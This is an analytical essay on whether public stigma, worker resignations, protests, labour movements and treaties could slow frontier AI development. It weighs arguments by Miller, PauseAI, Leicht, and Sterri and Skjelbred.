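People who worry about doing harm are the most likely to quit a job that others condemn. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril, according to L'ADN's *Face à l'IA, les salariés des Big Tech démissionnent*. The magazine also interviewed Clara Fulks, whose last employer connected big technology companies with outside experts. Fulks raised ethical objections almost daily. Her colleagues understood but wouldn't risk their jobs, so she left. Another worker, Izzy Wise, disliked helping clients use AI to cut staff, and arranged to train his replacement before he left.

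Stigma could therefore make a company both smaller and less careful. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them cautious, and stigma drives out 300 of the cautious ones and 100 of the others. The company has lost 40% of its researchers and will probably work more slowly. But the cautious share has fallen from 40% to about 17%, so fewer people would object if a new model behaved strangely in testing.

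Whether a smaller but less careful workforce would be better depends on whether careful staff can make these systems safe. People who think they can will want them to stay, but anyone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system will prefer a smaller workforce, even a careless one, because it would take longer to build such a system. Miller holds roughly the second view. In the comments on *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he sees no prospect of technical safety work slowing reckless development, and says it often just helps companies look responsible.

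The pressure would probably also weaken over time. Miller's 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, describes researchers in long-controversial fields as self-selected for stubbornness. The same would happen in AI, because the researchers who stayed would be the hardest to shame. And if AI systems do more of the research themselves, companies will need fewer of the people stigma could drive away.

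The same sorting happens among companies. American utilities that relied on nuclear power were less likely to cancel reactors, and specialist clinics took over abortions from general hospitals. OpenAI and Anthropic have little other business, so they would probably be the last to stop. Google could leave more easily, and Miller expects a tainted parent company to close its AI laboratory or sell it. Closing it would slow development, at least until rivals hired the staff. If Google sold it, the laboratory would keep working, as arms factories usually do under new owners. A sale could still slow the laboratory down, because it would lose access to Google's advertising profits and have to persuade outside investors to pay for each new model.

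### Other countries, armies and secret laboratories

Stigma in California has little effect on a researcher in Beijing. If every American company stopped and the best foreign laboratory was eight months behind, the world's most capable system would stay the same for about eight months, then improve at the foreign laboratory's pace. If American companies only slowed down, the foreign laboratory would take longer to catch up, but progress would still be delayed only until then.

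That calculation assumes foreign laboratories would carry on regardless. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI think the race is partly self-fulfilling, because Americans hurry out of fear of China and China hurries in response. They point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and that China added loss of control to its official list of AI risks in 2025. But they also cite a report that Beijing was preparing to spend $295 billion on data centres. A slower American industry might reassure Chinese leaders or convince them that they could win the race.

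Military laboratories could resist stigma better than companies, because their staff can believe they are protecting their country. Nuclear weapons laboratories kept recruiting throughout the protests of the 1980s. But many AI workers object to military work. In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionize partly to stop the company supplying the military, as Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. If they succeeded, an army could hire a contractor whose staff did not object.

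Stigma might also push AI development into secrecy. Cybercrime is more stigmatized than almost any legal business, yet it flourishes where governments tolerate or support it. Researchers can also work on AI in private more easily than on nuclear power or genetic engineering, which require controlled materials or specially equipped laboratories. Miller answers that terrorists and other outcasts wouldn't get far without large institutions behind them. That is probably true while the best models need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and expensive to run. It would become less true if stigma or regulation pushed researchers to find ways to train capable models with fewer chips. PauseAI itself expects that someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars.

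Campaigners try to keep AI development from moving elsewhere by asking all developers to stop together. Stop the AI Race wants the head of each major AI company to promise a pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same, according to Financial Express. An executive who claims to be racing only because others are has little excuse for refusing, so protesters can shame a refusal more easily than AI development itself. But the promise takes effect only once every competitor joins, so a company could make it, win some praise and keep training.

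### Why stigma in one country does not produce a treaty

Campaigners need an agreement between governments to bind competitors abroad. Miller thinks an agreement would be much easier to reach if AI became a major public concern in both the United States and China, and probably impossible without a global stigma. A stigma confined to the United States would not put the Chinese government under public pressure. It could even weaken the American negotiating position, because Chinese leaders would have less reason to offer anything in return if they expected American voters to force a slowdown anyway.

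Public feeling also doesn't reliably decide what a government does. Huge marches called for a nuclear freeze, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described one AI race between companies and another between superpowers, neither of them meaningfully regulated. He saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries, despite growing public disquiet (Ferguson 2026). According to Formosa Deportiva, President Trump said that autumn that he wanted AI companies to police themselves, although the companies were among those asking for federal and international rules. Even if both governments were willing to stop, each would need a way to check that the other had done so, and public disapproval can't provide one.

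Some campaigners hope that other countries can bring the two superpowers together. PauseAI's Australian volunteers argue that states such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender, though PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia when it published its strategy. One of its directors originally put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%, and by 2026 thought it was higher but nowhere near 50%. A potential donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones. Neither estimate was based on data, but they show that even sympathetic people consider a treaty unlikely.

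### Anger that misses frontier training

Even a strong backlash could also leave the most capable systems unaffected. A commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* predicted this in 2023, arguing that the triggers Miller describes mostly involve the misuse of narrow AI, such as deepfakes and hacked cars, and that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

Companies and governments could resolve many complaints about AI with little effect on training. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI, Bansal reports, and over 600 people who had lost jobs at Oracle asked for better severance terms. Both companies could meet these demands and keep building larger models. Governments could likewise ban sexual deepfakes and require labels on AI-generated pictures without delaying any training runs.

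Some restrictions could make matters worse. Leicht warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that keeping advanced models inside the companies that built them might look like a victory but be counterproductive. In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) explain how a ban on using AI in products and workplaces could backfire. Investors could keep funding research while they lobbied against the ban. When it ended, companies would suddenly release much more capable systems that nobody had tested gradually in ordinary use.

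But anger about present harms can lead people to care about larger ones. Hunter Glenn lost a copywriting job soon after his employer began using AI tools. When he protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in July 2026, he told the L.A. Times (*They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, 2026) that he worried more about the threat to civilization. Restrictions on products also reduce the revenue that pays for training. Revenue would fall most if people stopped using general-purpose chatbots and coding tools, and hardly at all if they only rejected fake videos.

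### Leaders, staff and safety researchers

Campaigners disagree most bitterly about safety researchers at AI companies. Supporters say someone inside has to test the models, argue for delay and warn the public if managers ignore a danger. Critics say the researchers make a reckless company look respectable. Safety work can also improve the product. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human ratings of their answers, which began partly as a safety technique, arguably made the models useful enough to sell.

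Miller has largely accepted that blame should fall only on those responsible for building AGI. That doesn't settle whether to blame a safety researcher at OpenAI, whose work might both prevent an accident and help launch the next model. In 2026 an AI policy specialist complained that the head of PauseAI US had repeatedly attacked people who work on AI safety, in one case for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. A PauseAI US staff member defended confronting people who join AI companies, including those in sales and design, because they could all find jobs elsewhere.

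One argument for sparing safety staff is that the public needs them as a source of evidence. Most people can't judge whether AI might cause human extinction, so they rely on AI scientists, some of whom work at these companies. Resignations such as Sharma's also carry weight because the person worked on the inside. A campaign that drove out every worried researcher at once would get brief publicity but leave nobody inside to report what the companies were doing.

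Some people who share Miller's fears object to condemning any employees yet. They argue that calling someone evil forces onlookers to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad person. If 90% of people already agree with the accuser, the accused loses, but if only 1% do, the accuser looks like a fanatic. Their example is meat-eating, which brings social penalties in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, while militant vegans elsewhere mostly damage their own reputation. Miller replies that most people already worry about AI and only need to learn that they are the majority. But the objection is about how many people already condemn those who build AI, which is not the same as how many worry about it.

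One compromise is to blame only the leaders of AI companies. The suffragette Constance Lytton described the policemen and prison guards who opposed her movement as good people and blamed those in charge. Employees might find it easier to join a campaign that treated them this way, but they would also have less reason to quit, which is a drawback if the campaign aims to leave the companies short of staff.

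### Polarization, capture and lost access

On 20 October 2026, American campaigners held a national walkout to "freeze" AI. Protesters at OpenAI's headquarters also called on Congress to regulate it, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organizers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed partners including a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, which opposes immigration enforcement. Such a coalition can reach many more people than a group devoted to extinction risk, but few of them will be Republicans.

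*The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a left-wing campaigner, warns that a split between left and right would be a serious problem and is almost inevitable. If only one party's supporters found AI companies shameful, researchers could escape the stigma by finding friends who didn't share that view, and the companies could wait for the other party to win an election.

Miller has tried to win over conservatives, but some readers of his speech thought he overdid it. He portrayed AI as a threat to marriage and religion posed by people conservatives already disliked, and a critic pointed out that liberals might defend AI for the same reason. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* suggests a stricter rule. Campaigners can't avoid arguing about treaties and limits on computing power, but they should stay out of unrelated disputes, such as immigration or the Middle East, because each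 one makes them less credible to people they need to persuade. That rule would exclude some of the walkout's partners, or at least some of their usual causes.

Even a united movement might not control what it achieves. In a 2026 discussion of PauseAI's strategy, one commenter relayed the worry that the group was gathering political support that more skilled operators would take over. The historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to restrain the railways but which the railways may have used to suppress competition. AI companies could similarly form a consortium, win seats on a panel that decides which research is safe, block their rivals and continue their own work under an exemption.

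Another commenter replied that even this would be better than an unregulated race, since fewer companies would be competing. That depends on whether the remaining companies slowed down once they were protected from competition. Da Rui said PauseAI guards against a takeover by making one clear demand that would be hard to distort without anyone noticing, and by keeping the right to withdraw its name from any local group that drifts. As an example, a volunteer said she had passed on a proposal for ethical investment guidelines on AI at a meeting of national groups, and within minutes a colleague with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could exploit it as they had exploited green labels. Such vigilance is useful, but correcting a colleague in a meeting is much easier than stopping a rich industry from rewriting a bill.

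PauseAI's better answer is that public concern about AI is growing anyway and someone will organize it, so the question is whether a group focused on catastrophic risk should do so. Keeping that focus will take work, since one of PauseAI Australia's directors estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

Leicht thinks a movement would struggle even if nobody captured it, because the right policies keep changing with the technology while movements become attached to their demands. A campaign for a legal limit of 10²⁵ calculations per training run, a threshold regulators once favoured, would be basically unworkable now. He also expects a movement to damage the experts who deal with governments. Most voters know little about AI safety, so they would judge the whole field by its most visible protesters. If officials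 discovered that the same donors had funded both the protests and the experts, they might dismiss even spontaneous public concern as manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thinks the ban's opponents succeeded partly because their opposition looked genuine.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* answers that experts have already tried working quietly with officials, with little result. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape them. In a 2025 poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, so people worried about it may need allies to get it discussed at all. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes finding those allies in unions, churches and town halls, around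 a shared worry about concentrated power. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow aims, such as artists defending copyright, because one group's mistakes would do less harm to the others. His plan protects the experts better, but it would probably produce many small restrictions and no stigma on frontier AI itself.

### Job loss as another route to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that mass unemployment is more likely to lead to a ban than fear of accidents. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, those workers would share a grievance and someone to blame. Existing unions could organize them, and small businesses facing ruin might join. Together they could demand that governments freeze AI before it took more jobs. A freeze would incidentally protect everyone from more dangerous systems.

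This argument depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments placate the rest with small concessions, and people who can't find work blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that campaigners might have to oppose policies that reduce the harm from job losses, such as a universal basic income, and perhaps even encourage faster automation. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but defend it as less objectionable than letting accidents happen, because society already allows companies to replace workers with machines with proper notice.

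The plan could also go badly wrong. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, make wars more likely and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Campaigners who had helped to speed up automation would also have no credibility with the workers they hoped to lead. The plan would need some people to cause the backlash and others to organize it, without the public finding out that they were working together. The prediction that rapid job losses would create a powerful constituency is still useful, because campaigners could prepare for those losses without causing them.

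That constituency might form too late, because AI could become dangerous in the laboratory before it replaced enough workers to provoke a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers will have to put AI into workplaces along the way, because they need sales to attract investors. That reply is weaker if a company's most valuable use of a new model is to speed up its own research. In June 2026 Ferguson noted that the unemployment people feared had not yet appeared. Technology workers are an early exception. Nearly 400,000 had lost their jobs since the start of 2025, according to Bansal, and an organizer said that most newcomers to her group now wanted a union. So far, technology workers have mostly sought severance pay, privacy and a say in how their employers use AI.

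Like PauseAI's constituency, a labour movement could succeed without making anyone ashamed, so this route is less demanding than Miller's at home. It has the same weakness abroad, because China doesn't allow independent trade unions. Its opposition might also be too broad. Sterri and Skjelbred think angry workers could turn against AI safety research, for fear that it would lead to the systems that replace them.

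### How strong a stigma would have to be

Some critics of Miller think only near-universal condemnation would make a difference. One argued that AI research would have to become as shameful as incest, so that a researcher could hardly find anyone willing to discuss it. Weaker stigma has not stopped pornography, which is a huge industry that employs plenty of capable engineers even though many people disapprove of it and few would boast of working in it. Its customers hide what they watch, and people could hide their use of AI too.

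Miller replies that pornography is unusually cheap to make. A producer needs only a few performers, a small crew and some thousands of dollars, so very few people have to cooperate. A frontier model needs vast sums of money, scarce specialists, chips, electricity and a data centre, and any supplier that refused could cause delay. The difference is real, but Miller's argument assumes that suppliers would refuse. A bank loses almost nothing by avoiding a small pornography studio, whereas a chipmaker that avoided AI developers would lose some of its best customers.

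He also cites fields such as behaviour genetics and intelligence research, where he says stigma discouraged students, cut government funding and kept researchers out of leading journals. These examples suggest that stigma can slow research even when it is far from universal. But academics in those fields depend on grants and journals that their critics can influence, while AI companies have paying customers and can publish results on their own websites.

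The more modest defence is that a stigma can help by slowing companies, even if it stops none of them. Suppose it raised the cost of research by 10% and companies kept their budgets the same. Work that would have taken three years would take nearly four months longer. The value of that delay would depend on what governments and safety researchers did with the time. But a company that believes it is close to an enormous prize has good reason to ask investors for the extra money, and if they provided it, there would be no delay.

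A weak stigma might do more harm than none. The most scrupulous researchers would leave at the first sign of disapproval, while suppliers, investors and more determined staff would leave only if it became severe. If the stigma stayed below that level, the companies would lose many of their most careful people but slow down only a little. Similarly, a stigma that slowed AI only in the countries where people were most concerned would let less concerned countries take the lead.
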